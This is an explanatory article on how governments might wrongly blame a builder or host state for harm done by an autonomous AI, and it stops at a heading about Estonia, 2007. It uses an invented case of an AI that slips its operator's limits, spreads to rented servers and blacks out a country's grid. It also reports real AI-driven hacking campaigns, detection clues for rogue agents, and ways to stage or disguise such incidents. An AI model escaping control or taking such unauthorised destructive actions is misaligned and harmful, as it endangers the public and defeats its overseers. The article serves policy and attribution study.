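# Misattributing an autonomous AI's actions to the state that hosts or built it

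## What does it mean to blame a state for what an AI did?

AI agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks using software tools and the internet, without a person approving each step. Some can break into computer networks, and in 2026 agents entered foreign government systems, including an Australian health website, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). A government that suffers serious harm in this way has to decide who is behind it, and it may be that nobody gave an order. Misattribution means reaching the wrong answer. The most important mistake here is treating what an AI did on its own as the deliberate act of the country where its developer works or where its computers are located. A government can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real attack as an accident.

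### An invented case

Suppose a company in State A trains an AI, and an engineering firm in State D pays to use it to test the firm's software. During the testing, the AI gets around the limits the firm set and moves to rented computers in State B. From there it breaks into the systems that control State C's power grid. Substations shut down and a large part of the country loses power. Nobody in any of the four countries told the AI to interfere with a power grid, and nobody manages to stop it for several days.

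State A is the builder state, where the AI's developer is based. State B is the host state, where the computers running the AI are located. State C is the victim state, which suffers the harm and must decide how to respond. The engineering firm is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that set the AI running. An operator may be separate from the developer and based outside both the builder state and the host state, as this one is.

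The roles can also overlap. A developer that tests its own model on its own machines is also the operator, and a single country is the builder state, host state and home of the operator. If the AI runs in data centres in several countries, the incident has several host states, and State C may be one of them. The operator can also be a government. In November 2025 the US developer Anthropic disclosed that suspected Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude to automate a hacking campaign, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). The builder state was the United States and, if the suspicion is right, the operator worked for China.

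On the first morning, State C knows almost none of this. Its engineers see the outage and some connections from State B. Later they may recognise the model as the work of State A's company. The firm in State D may not appear in the logs. So the early clues point to States A and B, neither of which gave an order, and away from State D, where the trouble began.

### Four explanations for the same blackout

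"State A attacked us" means that the damage was intentional and that State A's government intended it. The same city blackouts could have four different explanations, and how accurate the statement is depends on which one is true.

| What happened | Is "State A attacked us" true? | What State C can still hold against State A |
|---|---|---|
| State A ordered the damage | True | The attack itself |
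| State A tolerated it | Partly false: State A launched nothing, but chose to let the damage go on | Standing by when it could have helped |
| State A's company lost control | False, or partly false if the AI belonged to State A's own forces | Careless development or weak supervision, if there was any |
| A third party stole, rented or downloaded the model | False of State A, though perhaps true of another state | Poor security or lax checks on customers; very little if the developer had published the model for anyone to use |

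Toleration requires that State A's government knew of the harm and could have done something about it. The government did not tolerate the blackout if it first learned of it from the newspapers, or if it knew but had no means of reaching the machines in State B. State B can also tolerate the damage, if it knows what the rented computers are doing and leaves them switched on.

The explanation can also change during an incident. Suppose the company loses control of the AI on Monday and tells its government on Tuesday, and the government, which regards State C as a rival, says nothing until Friday. Accusing the government of an attack would have been plainly false on Monday but would be partly true by Friday, even though the government never gave an order.

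A harder case arises when the AI that escapes belongs to the state itself. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) warns that armed forces may lose control of agents they build to plan and carry out cyber operations. Suppose State A's cyber command sends such an agent to spy on State C's ministries, and the agent goes on to the power grid by itself. State A launched the spying operation, but not the one against the grid. If a human officer had disobeyed orders in this way, the state would still be responsible. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a military cyber officer who uses official infrastructure to disable another state's power grid without authorisation. The act still counts as the state's own. It is less clear whether lawyers should reason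 the same way about software, but it would be odd to treat State A as uninvolved.

If a third party used the model, State A's position depends greatly on whether that party stole it, rented it or downloaded it. A thief copies the model's parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the developer may not notice for months. A customer who rents access usually works through the developer's service, so the developer tends to have records and can close the account. If the model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published its parameters, anyone can download it and run it anywhere, and no one can recall the copies. State A could therefore help State C a good deal if the culprit was a paying customer, but hardly at all if the culprit downloaded the model.

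If the third party is the intelligence service of State D, State C is right that a state attacked it but wrong about which one. If the third party was secretly working for State A, then State A ordered the damage. The explanations can also combine. In the invented case, a customer rented the model, and then neither the customer nor the developer could stop it. That makes it a loss of control, since nobody chose the target.

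### Rogue AI and loss of control

A rogue AI is an AI system taking consequential actions that nobody responsible for it ordered or can promptly stop. The term describes the system's conduct and does not imply malice or consciousness. Loss of control occurs when a developer or operator becomes unable to direct, contain or shut down an AI system. The two usually occur together, but a stolen model is out of its developer's control without being rogue as long as the thief directs it.

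Charlotte Stix and colleagues surveyed the published definitions of loss of control for *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) and concluded that they differ too much to yield a common meaning. Two of the differences matter for blame.

Definitions of loss of control differ partly in whose control counts. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) say control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) say it is lost when the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does. (They called this state hypothetical in February 2026, but in August their institute titled its follow-up *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.) The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the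 science by a large panel of experts, requires that the system be outside anyone's control. A stolen model is therefore a loss of control under the developer-based definition, but an ordinary crime or act of espionage under the expert panel's, because someone still controls it.

The definitions also differ in how hard recovery has to be. The expert panel reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, is much broader, covering the risks of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A bill before the US Senate is broader still. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise it, the bill would include an AI that merely operates beyond its intended scope.

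A blackout that ends after several days might not meet the expert panel's definition of loss of control, but it would meet the European one. The wider European definition is the useful one for State C, which has to choose a response in the first hours, long before anyone can say whether recovery is impossible. Uuk and colleagues describe a finer scale from Stix and colleagues. "Deviation" does little harm and is easy to end, "bounded" loss of control does severe harm that people can still interrupt, and "strict" loss of control does severe harm that is very hard to interrupt. The invented case is bounded, though State C learns that only afterwards.

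Uuk and colleagues separate active loss of control, in which an AI gets around human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer follow them. The passive kind falls outside the problem of misattribution. It happens slowly and at home, so a foreign government has little reason to suspect an attack.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides incidents into adversarial ones, in which an AI works against the people trying to control it, and accidental ones, which arise from the wider system, for instance when many AI agents interact faster than people can supervise. "Adversarial" describes the AI here, not a hostile country, but State C's officials could easily misunderstand the word if they heard of an adversarial incident involving a State A model. From State A's point of view, both kinds are accidents.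 Gruetzemacher recommends automatic cut-outs for accidental incidents, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, and a planned series of increasingly strong measures for adversarial ones, because the system adapts to whatever people try.

People may also release an AI on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda for the field, lists the deliberate release of highly agentic systems as one of the routes to loss of control. Whoever released the AI is to blame for the release, even if nobody chose the power grid as a target. If that person was an official acting for State A, the accusation that State A attacked is again partly false and partly true.

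### Technical, political and legal attribution

Attribution means deciding who is behind an act, and governments use the word for three separate decisions. Chen and colleagues, a group of Chinese and European lawyers, define all three.

Technical attribution establishes the facts of an operation, such as its origin, methods and infrastructure. In the invented case, it finds that State A's company trained the model and that the model ran on computers in State B. Political attribution is a public or strategic declaration of responsibility, as when State C's president names State A on television. Legal attribution assigns conduct to a state under the international law of state responsibility. The president's speech alone cannot justify countermeasures, because only legal attribution can support them. Countermeasures are steps short of force, which would otherwise be unlawful, that an injured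 state takes to make the wrongdoer stop and repair the harm.

Governments have considerable freedom over political attribution. Canada's official position, collected by the CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia, draws the same three-way distinction and adds that states have no obligation to publish the basis for an attribution. EU Cyber Direct's *Three tales of attribution in cyberspace* says that the decision to name a state is often more political than legal. State C could keep silent even if it knew exactly whose model it was, or accuse State A while knowing very little.

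A correct technical finding can therefore lead to a false accusation. Kastelic (2022), in *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents*, lists several ways this happens. One is to assume that a state must answer for an operation because it came from that state's territory. In the invented case, that assumption puts the blame on State B. With AI, people may also assume that a state is guilty because the developer is from there, which puts the blame on State A. People rarely blame a country for a shooting because the rifle was made there, but the inference is more tempting with an AI because the developer may still be running the model or may at least know how to shut it down.

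Herbert Lin, writing for the Hoover Institution, distinguishes between identifying the machine, the person pressing the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. With a rogue AI, investigators can find the machine but learn that nobody was pressing the keys. They may still find a person who started the AI on some harmless job days earlier, but knowing what that person intended would not explain what happened to the power grid. Chen and colleagues describe the same gap in legal terms, arguing that automated systems that act with little or no human intervention obscure the human agency on which lawyers have traditionally based a state's responsibility.

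### Why the answer matters

Balancing means arming, allying or acting to check a power or threat. After the blackout, State C could balance against State A, or join State A in balancing against the AI.

State C would struggle to guard against State A while seeking its help to stop a rogue AI. If State A ordered the attack, State C has good reason to ready its forces, call on its allies, cut its network links with State A and keep its investigators' findings secret. If the AI is rogue, State C needs State A's company to explain how the model works and how to stop it, and State B to switch off the computers. To get that help, it may have to share logs that it would hide from an enemy. Cutting the links could shut out the engineers who know the model best. If State C mobilises, State A's generals have a reason to mobilise too, and are less likely to let their country's leading AI company share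 its secrets.

The opposite mistake is also harmful. If State A did order the attack and State C treats it as an accident, State C shows its evidence to State A and leaves it free to attack again.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, gave officials and analysts a choice of this kind in crisis exercises at the US research organisation RAND. The participants regarded the main options as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly rush forces into position against China around Taiwan while seeking China's close cooperation against an AI spreading through the world's networks. Some measures make sense whoever is responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker may have entered, so State C can start on those at once, while still working out what to believe about State A.

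## Can investigators tell a rogue AI from a state operation?

Investigators can usually learn more about how an intrusion happened than about who wanted it. AI agents widen this gap because most clues linking an intrusion to a government are traces of human operators, such as their working hours, language and mistakes. A rogue AI leaves few such traces, and so does an AI that a state has launched and left to run.

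### From the hacked machine to the government behind it

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. The tactical level covers how the intruder got in and what the code did, the operational level covers the shape of the whole campaign and the sort of attacker who could have mounted it, and the strategic level covers who was responsible and why. Analysts move back and forth between the levels, and they are less certain at the higher ones because files on a hacked machine can show how a break-in worked but rarely the motive.

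One of their examples closely resembles State C's blackout. They write that a cyberattack that causes a small power cut could be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something much larger, or an accident during reconnaissance. So investigators cannot infer even human hackers' intent from the damage alone.

To get further, investigators need evidence from outside the hacked network. In the Moonlight Maze case, US investigators discovered in 1998 that intruders had been taking data from the Defense Department, NASA, universities and others. A military task force started from the digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. According to Rid and Buchanan, this wider evidence let investigators attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable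 certainty.

### Two campaigns in which AI did most of the work

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the 2025 hacking campaign that used Claude had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. People chose the targets and stepped in at set points. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

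Anthropic called the group Chinese and state-sponsored with "high confidence", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, but did not publish its evidence for that link. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcha quoted by CyberScoop, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical details, such as the attacker's tools and computers, that investigators normally publish. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can use them to find out whether the same campaign has hit them. Without them, outsiders had to take Anthropic's word. Anthropic may well be right, but a government deciding whether to retaliate would want more evidence.

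The second campaign came to light a year later. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google's analysts named "exploit_agent". It compares widely used software before and after each security update, infers which flaw the update fixed, writes code to exploit the flaw and runs it against machines whose owners have not yet updated. No person took part in any stage of the intrusion. The victims' data suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. The tools worked fast and left conspicuous traces, but Google named no group or state. It attributed the campaign to Russian speakers based on Russian-language comments in the code.

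Full automation did not make exploit_agent a rogue AI. One of its files had instructions for where to enter the access keys for "auto-exploitation", which suggests that somebody set the system up to break into computers. Otto also mentions the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for developers, in the summer of 2026 and did not appear to have specific targets. In both cases, the victim's logs would show an AI breaking in without a human operator. The cases differ in what people had asked for beforehand, which the logs would not show because it happened on someone else's computers.

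### What remains of each clue when an AI acts alone

Hackers reuse code to save effort, so a rare piece of code can link two operations. Researchers were fairly sure that the people who wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, also wrote the spying program Duqu, because the two shared key modules that were not widely available. An AI agent can write new code for each target or rely on public tools, as the group using Claude mostly did, so investigators may have to rely on the agent's own habits. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control, suggests looking for statistical fingerprints such as the cloud providers an agent picks by default. It rates this clue, which can at best identify the model, as medium in both feasibility and value.

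Infrastructure provides better evidence. An attacker can hijack, rent or own a server, and a rented server comes with registration records and logs. A rogue AI also needs computers, and unless it runs on its own copy of its parameters, it must keep sending requests to the company that hosts the model. Bollinger and colleagues consider this traffic the most reliable place to look, because a small number of cloud providers handle it. In the invented case, the traffic could lead State C's investigators to the account of the engineering firm in State D. But an AI that has learned to steal passwords may be using the account of a customer who knows nothing about it.

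Working hours lose most of their value as evidence when the hacker is an AI agent, which can run around the clock. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the hackers' control servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, matching business hours in Shanghai. Constant activity suggests a machine, but it does not distinguish a rogue agent from one following instructions, and Bollinger and colleagues give it a low value because it is easy to mimic. Pauses may be more informative. If an agent repeatedly stops before each serious step and resumes a few minutes later, as Claude did in the 2025 campaign, someone is probably approving those steps. If the approvals also arrive only during one country's office hours, their timing is a clue to where that person works. The absence of pauses does little to show that an agent is rogue,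 since exploit_agent ran without them on behalf of the people who built it.

Hackers have often given themselves away through their language and mistakes. Analysts at the security company Kaspersky suspected that native Spanish speakers were behind one spying program because its files contained Spanish slang. A model can write comments in any language, so investigators can learn little from its wording about the people behind it, though instructions that people wrote for the agent may reflect their habits.

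The choice of targets is still some evidence. Spies usually want particular secrets, and thieves go after credit cards. A rogue AI gathering computers and funds would take whatever was easy to reach, so its victims might have nothing in common. The experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed put more trust in two related signs: an agent that does far more than its task requires, and one that applies the skill of a state to a trivial goal. In the blackout, both would suggest a rogue AI. They would be weaker evidence if the AI had started out on a real spying mission, since it would then have a state's target list and might have gone too far down it.

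The skill and preparation an attack required used to narrow the list of suspects sharply. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of Iran's centrifuges and probably some centrifuges to practise on, which ruled out nearly everyone except a few governments. AI makes the skill easier to acquire but does not make centrifuges much easier to obtain, so an attack that required physical rehearsal would still point to a state.

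The most useful clues come from inside the suspected government or company. An intercepted order would show that State A attacked. Failing to find an order proves little, because a rogue AI would have acted without one and competent services hide theirs. But when a company loses control of an AI, its engineers rush to revoke passwords and officials call to ask what is happening. If State C's spies overheard this, they would have better evidence of an accident than anything on State C's own machines, although State A could stage it. Small countries may have no spies in a position to listen.

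The developer's records could be even better evidence if the AI was running on the developer's service. Anthropic could see that the 2025 group had told Claude it was helping legitimate security firms with defensive testing, which no victim could have learned from its own network. For a rogue AI, the records might show that someone gave it a harmless instruction at the start and that no one mentioned a power grid. But State A's company would hold those records, so State C would also need a reason to believe them.

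### Lineage shows who built the model

An AI has a lineage for investigators to look into, but no friends or ideology. Bollinger and colleagues use "lineage" to mean the laboratory that built the model, the training that shaped it and the setting in which someone deployed it. They argue that investigators can trace this lineage in the early stages of a loss of control, and that attribution gets harder as the agent acquires its own infrastructure. When they wrote in June 2026, they had no confirmed incident to test this on.

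This definition combines two things that State C should keep separate: the model's identity and the trail back to the job the AI was doing when the trouble began. Investigators can still identify the model after it moves to new servers if they seize a copy of its parameters and compare them with the developer's. The trail, which bears on whether anyone gave an order, gets harder to follow with every new account and machine. Late in an incident, State C could be certain that State A's company built the AI but not know who set it running.

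A model's lineage shows where it was built. State A's company would be the builder whether State A's generals ordered the blackout, a criminal rented the model, or the model escaped from a test. Identifying Claude would still have helped a victim of the 2025 campaign, because it would have led the victim to a company with records.

Identifying an open-weight model often doesn't help investigators find who was running it, because the developer has no customer list or log of instructions to check. People can also change the model's behavior by training it further. Bollinger and colleagues found that outsiders can observe less as agents move from cloud services to local machines. Exploit_agent used both leading commercial models and locally hosted ones, which could leave a commercial provider with a record of some of the requests and nobody outside the group with a record of the rest.

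### A worked example

Suppose State C's analysts are choosing between three explanations for the blackout. They initially assign a probability of 0.6 to State A having ordered it, 0.1 to a rogue AI having caused it, and 0.3 to a third party having caused it using State A's model. These numbers are only illustrative.

Then a laboratory confirms that the model came from State A's company. This finding is equally likely under all three explanations. If that likelihood is 0.9, the analysts multiply all three starting probabilities by 0.9, rescale the results to add up to 1, and get the same 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 they started with. The finding should therefore not make anyone more inclined to blame State A's government.

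Next, the analysts learn that the AI also damaged State A's own systems. This would be unlikely if State A had ordered the attack, quite likely if the AI was rogue, and possible if a third party was using it. They multiply the starting probability of each explanation by the likelihood of the new evidence under that explanation, then divide each product by the sum of the products, 0.15.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Likelihood of the new evidence | Product | New probability |
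|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A ordered it | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Rogue AI | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.4 |
| Third party using State A's model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.4 |

State A was the leading suspect and is now the least likely, but the probability that somebody ordered the attack is still 0.6 because the third party may have wanted the blackout. The evidence did much more to clear State A than to show that the AI was rogue.

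The result depends a good deal on the starting probabilities. If the model were open-weight, the analysts might begin with 0.2 for State A, 0.1 for a rogue AI and 0.7 for a third party. The same evidence would then leave State A at about 0.05 and a third party at about 0.67. These probabilities alone don't settle how State C should respond. In the game-theoretic model of Edwards and Axelrod (2017), the victim's best choice depends on how much it knows, how vulnerable the attacker is, what each outcome is worth and what the two sides believe about each other.

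### Planted evidence

On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disrupted the wireless network and the Games' website. Security companies named it Olympic Destroyer and soon found similarities between its code and that of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups. The link to Lazarus, a group that works for North Korea, looked especially strong because a hidden header, which records the tools used to build a file, exactly matched one from Lazarus's malware.

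Researchers at Kaspersky then checked the header against the rest of the file and found that it described an older set of development tools than the one used to build the code. Somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus program to mislead investigators. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack.

The forgery failed because two of its details were inconsistent. Rid and Buchanan had warned that language clues and working hours are easy to fake, and recommended checking many sources against each other, including some the forger cannot reach. The same advice applies to AI, but an attacker who wants to frame State A can now use State A's model instead of imitating its hackers, so the evidence of the model's origin will be genuine.

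An attacker could also make an attack it ordered look like an AI acting on its own, by giving an agent a broad goal, never checking in, and leaving behind notes in which the AI appears to have chosen the power grid as its target. Governments that want to be able to deny an operation already have some reason to avoid check-ins, because investigators might find evidence of any contact with an operator.

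In the worked example, suppose State C thinks State A might damage a few of its own systems as cover, and so raises the likelihood of that evidence under a State A order from 0.05 to 0.3. The probability that State A gave the order then returns to its starting value of 0.6. Damage at home is imperfect evidence even when it isn't deliberate. NotPetya, the malware that the US and British governments blamed on the Russian military, spread out of Ukraine in 2017 and hit the Russian oil company Rosneft among many others. The damage would clear State A only if it were worse than any government would plausibly inflict on itself as a disguise.

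### Will AI make attribution easier or harder?

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, worry that AI could produce sophisticated cyberattacks and biological weapons whose origins are very hard to trace, and could spread disinformation to hide the culprit. This would weaken deterrence, which works only on attackers who think they might get caught. They raise these possibilities but do not test them.

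The number of attacks also makes investigation harder. Otto reports that Google counted 22 previously unknown software flaws under attack in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws that October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, most of them useless and probably written by AI. Skilled investigators were already scarce when Rid and Buchanan wrote, and each now has more to sort through.

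But AI agents often leave evidence, including written records. In the 2025 campaign, Claude kept structured notes of the services it found, the passwords it collected and the progress of each attack. A careful human hacker would avoid keeping such notes, because investigators who recovered them could use them to reconstruct much of the attack. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyze the data. When attackers rent a model, its developer can also see their work in a way that the makers of ordinary hacking tools never could. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes how the company traced one AI-assisted campaign against Ukrainian and European governments to a Russian speaker using the handle "JackPoterz". The company judged its attribution consistent with public reporting that tied the campaign to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group.

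*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews dozens of features of cyber conflict, including the difficulty of quick or exact attribution, and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. AI's effect on attribution is probably mixed too. It should help investigators reconstruct an intrusion and recognise the model used, but it makes it harder to find the person responsible, or to show that there was none, unless a developer has records and is willing to share them. The case for optimism about attribution therefore weakens as open-weight models improve, because attackers who can run a capable model on their own machines have no reason to use one that a developer can monitor.

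### How long attribution takes

Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that attribution is tedious but that, contrary to conventional wisdom, investigators have attributed much of the significant cyber activity. The well-known cases took from weeks to years. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony Pictures hack less than four weeks after it came to light in November 2014. Britain and the United States took almost eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya. US officials were telling reporters within about two weeks of the Olympic Destroyer attack that Russia was responsible, but criminal charges came 32 months after the attack.

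The dates of public attributions overstate the time investigators need, since governments also have political reasons for naming a state late or not at all. Investigators can reach private conclusions much sooner but with less evidence, and Rid and Buchanan warn that in a serious crisis political events may move faster than the investigation. All of these cases also had a human culprit. To conclude that an AI was rogue, investigators would have to rule out a hidden order, which usually takes longer than finding a visible one.

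Anthropic had the attackers' accounts and their instructions to Claude in its own records in September 2025, but it still spent ten days mapping the extent of the campaign, which is longer than State C's blackout lasts.

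## Why would a government suspect another state first?

State C will probably have to respond before its investigators finish, so its first guess about the cause of the blackout matters a great deal. Officials are likely to suspect a hostile state first because of past attacks, the psychology of leaders, the politics of responding and the structure of security agencies. In past cases, governments have taken from a day to several months to correct such a suspicion.

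### What past attacks have taught governments

The best reason to suspect a state is that states, or groups they shelter, have carried out most of the worst known cyberattacks. Investigators traced the Sony hack, NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer to governments. In August 2026, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and the FBI warned that a China-linked group called QTFY was targeting military and critical infrastructure networks (NSA, 2026).

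Chinese officials also have foreign suspects in mind. Feng (2026) reports in *China rejects US cyber smear*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that the Foreign Ministry dismissed the QTFY accusation the next day and accused the NSA of attacking China's National Time Service Center. The Chinese security company 360 told the newspaper that it had identified 60 foreign hacking groups. If an American model blacked out a Chinese city, officials in Beijing would probably suspect those groups before considering that the model had acted on its own.

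This record is weaker evidence than it looks. Intelligence agencies look hardest where they already suspect a state, and most of the famous cases are ones where they found a state responsible. Most of the cases also date from years when no AI could have carried out such an attack by itself, so State C cannot use them to estimate how often a rogue AI would be the cause today.

### Leaders see too much planning

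In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the US political scientist Robert Jervis proposed, as his ninth hypothesis, that leaders "see the behavior of others as more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". He made the same point in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Leaders know about the bargaining, confusion and ignored instructions behind their own policies, but they see only the results of another government's. They then look for a rational plan that would explain those results, although they know that no such plan would explain their own behaviour.

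One of his examples resembles the problem of a rogue AI. In the late 1880s the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their representatives on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own representatives were obeying instructions and that the other side's were carrying out official policy. Both governments became more suspicious, though neither had wanted the provocations.

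Two more of the hypotheses apply to the blackout. When another state's action causes harm, leaders tend to believe that the harm was intended. And when leaders are not hiding their own intentions, they tend to assume that others can see those intentions. State A's ministers know they ordered nothing, so they might not realise how guilty they look, and might wait for the facts before calling State C.

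A state's past aggression can strengthen suspicion of it. Jervis notes that for at least ten years after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, most European statesmen believed that Bismarck, the German chancellor, had aggressive plans, although his main aim was to keep things as they were. His manoeuvres to preserve peace looked much like his earlier ones to prepare for war. If State A has hacked State C before, State C's officials will interpret the blackout with that attack in mind.

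Jervis drew these hypotheses from diplomatic history and psychological experiments, and a historian can always find examples of leaders who were too suspicious. He thought leaders were too suspicious more often than they were too trusting, but that suspicion could still be sensible, because a leader has to consider how much harm each mistake would do as well as how likely it is.

To put his argument into numbers, let *p* be the probability that State A ordered the attack, *M* the harm from trusting State A if it did, and *F* the harm from treating State A as an enemy if it did not. Suspicion has the lower expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If misplaced trust does nine times as much harm as a false accusation, the threshold is 0.1. State C should then treat State A as hostile even at 0.2, the probability the analysts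 reached after learning of the damage to State A's own systems.

A rogue AI changes this calculation, because State C may lose the help of State A's engineers if it makes a false accusation. If that makes the two mistakes equally harmful, the threshold rises to 0.5, and a probability of 0.2 is far below it. Officials used to ordinary espionage may still be applying the old threshold.

### A state can be threatened or bargained with

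If a state is responsible, State C's leaders can respond in familiar ways, such as threatening it, imposing sanctions or negotiating. At their Geneva summit in June 2021, US President Joe Biden told Russian President Vladimir Putin that ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure should be off limits, according to S&P Global's *Biden tells Putin to keep cyberattacks off energy, critical facilities* (2021). He also raised a hypothetical case in which criminals in Florida or Maine attacked the pipelines from Russia's oil fields, which Putin could understand as a warning. State C's leaders could not take the same approach with a rogue AI, because it has no president to meet or oil fields to threaten.

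None of this is evidence that a state was responsible. But officials who have to say every day what they are doing about the blackout will find it easier if there is a government to confront, and that may affect how they read uncertain evidence. Even if the AI is rogue, pressure on States A and B can still be useful, but State C risks punishing them for an order nobody gave.

### Agencies that watch other states

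Jervis observed that some parts of a bureaucracy feel it is their job to be suspicious of all other states. He compared this to an experiment in which Hans Toch and Richard Schulte showed ambiguous pictures to police students. Advanced students saw more violence in them than beginners did. Jervis cautioned that nobody could say which group saw the pictures more accurately, since training may have taught students to notice real violence as well as to imagine it.

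People also interpret a message according to what they are already worried about. On 27 November 1941 Washington warned General Short, the army commander at Pearl Harbor, to expect "hostile action". Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short was preoccupied with sabotage and thought the warning referred to that.

In State C, the first reports of the blackout would go to people who spend their careers tracking foreign hackers. They know the names and methods of State A's hacking groups and may have recently briefed ministers about them. Few governments have a body of similar size and standing whose job is to argue that a foreign AI might have acted alone. An official who suspects this may have less evidence to show and less influence over the decision.

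### Healey's spectrum of state responsibility

A government can hold another state responsible to different degrees. *Beyond Attribution* (Healey, 2012), a brief for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, argued that policymakers often need to know "who is to blame?" more than "who did it?" It proposed ten categories of state responsibility, from attacks that a government forbids and helps to stop, to attacks that it carries out itself.

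| Healey's category | What the government does | How it could apply to the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack | State A sends engineers, or State B switches off the computers |
| 2. State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates but cannot stop it | State B tries to find the rented computers and fails |
| 3. State-ignored | Knows of the attack but takes no official action | State A learns of the loss of control and says nothing |
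| 4. State-encouraged | Encourages outside attackers as a matter of policy | State A praises hackers who use the model against State C |
| 5. State-shaped | Gives outside attackers some support | State A gives those hackers money or computers |
| 6. State-coordinated | Suggests details of the operation to them | State A suggests the power grid as a target |
| 7. State-ordered | Directs outside attackers to act for it | State A hires the hackers to cause the blackout |
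| 8. State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of part of its own cyber forces, which attacks | State A's military AI leaves its spying mission for the grid |
| 9. State-executed | Attacks with forces under its direct control | State A's cyber command orders the blackout |
| 10. State-integrated | Combines its own forces with outside attackers | State A's cyber command and hired hackers work together |

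In the hypothetical case, States A and B must be placed separately on the spectrum. A state that cooperates once it hears of the blackout belongs in category 1 or 2, but it could fall into category 3 if it does nothing. Categories 4 to 7 don't apply because they require people to have been using the AI to attack State C, and nobody was.

Healey had human attackers in mind, so his categories fit an autonomous AI imperfectly. His eighth category covers officers who defy their government, and it has to be stretched somewhat to include a military AI that exceeds its mission. The first hours are also hard to classify, because State A's government has neither helped nor refused to help until somebody tells it about the blackout. State C would therefore have to ask State A for help before choosing a category.

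The spectrum makes it easier to press a government for help without accusing it of an attack. But Healey also wanted to hold nations responsible for major attacks that come from their territory or their citizens, which comes close to the reasoning Kastelic listed as a source of false accusations. The two positions are compatible if "responsible" means obliged to help stop the attack, but a frightened public may not understand "State B is responsible" that way.

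### Solar Sunrise, 1998

In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified US military systems while the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf for a possible confrontation with Iraq. Investigators, who called the case Solar Sunrise, found that the intruders had passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few internet gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023). The timing, the route and the choice of military targets all seemed to implicate Iraq.

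Early in the search for who had broken into US military computers, deputy defence secretary John Hamre told President Clinton that the intrusions might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps fired by Iraq, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. Hamre also called them the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen. The culprits were two 16-year-olds in California and an older teenager in Israel who guided them. They had used a known weakness in a common operating system, and two months earlier the military had told its administrators to fix it.

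Correcting the mistake took a little over three weeks. Investigators had to seek nine court orders to trace the intruders from one internet provider to the next. On 25 February agents searched the Californians' homes and both confessed, according to an FBI document published by the National Security Archive. Hamre said in Kozaryn (1998), *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, that after about a week officials already thought the intruders were probably ordinary hackers, but the overseas connections kept them from being sure.

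In Solar Sunrise, US officials never acted on their suspicion of Iraq, and the intruders only got into unclassified systems. With the power out in State C, its leaders might not wait three weeks before acting. The Solar Sunrise case also ended with confessions, but investigators who trace a rogue AI may find nobody who can confess to choosing the target.

### Estonia, 2007

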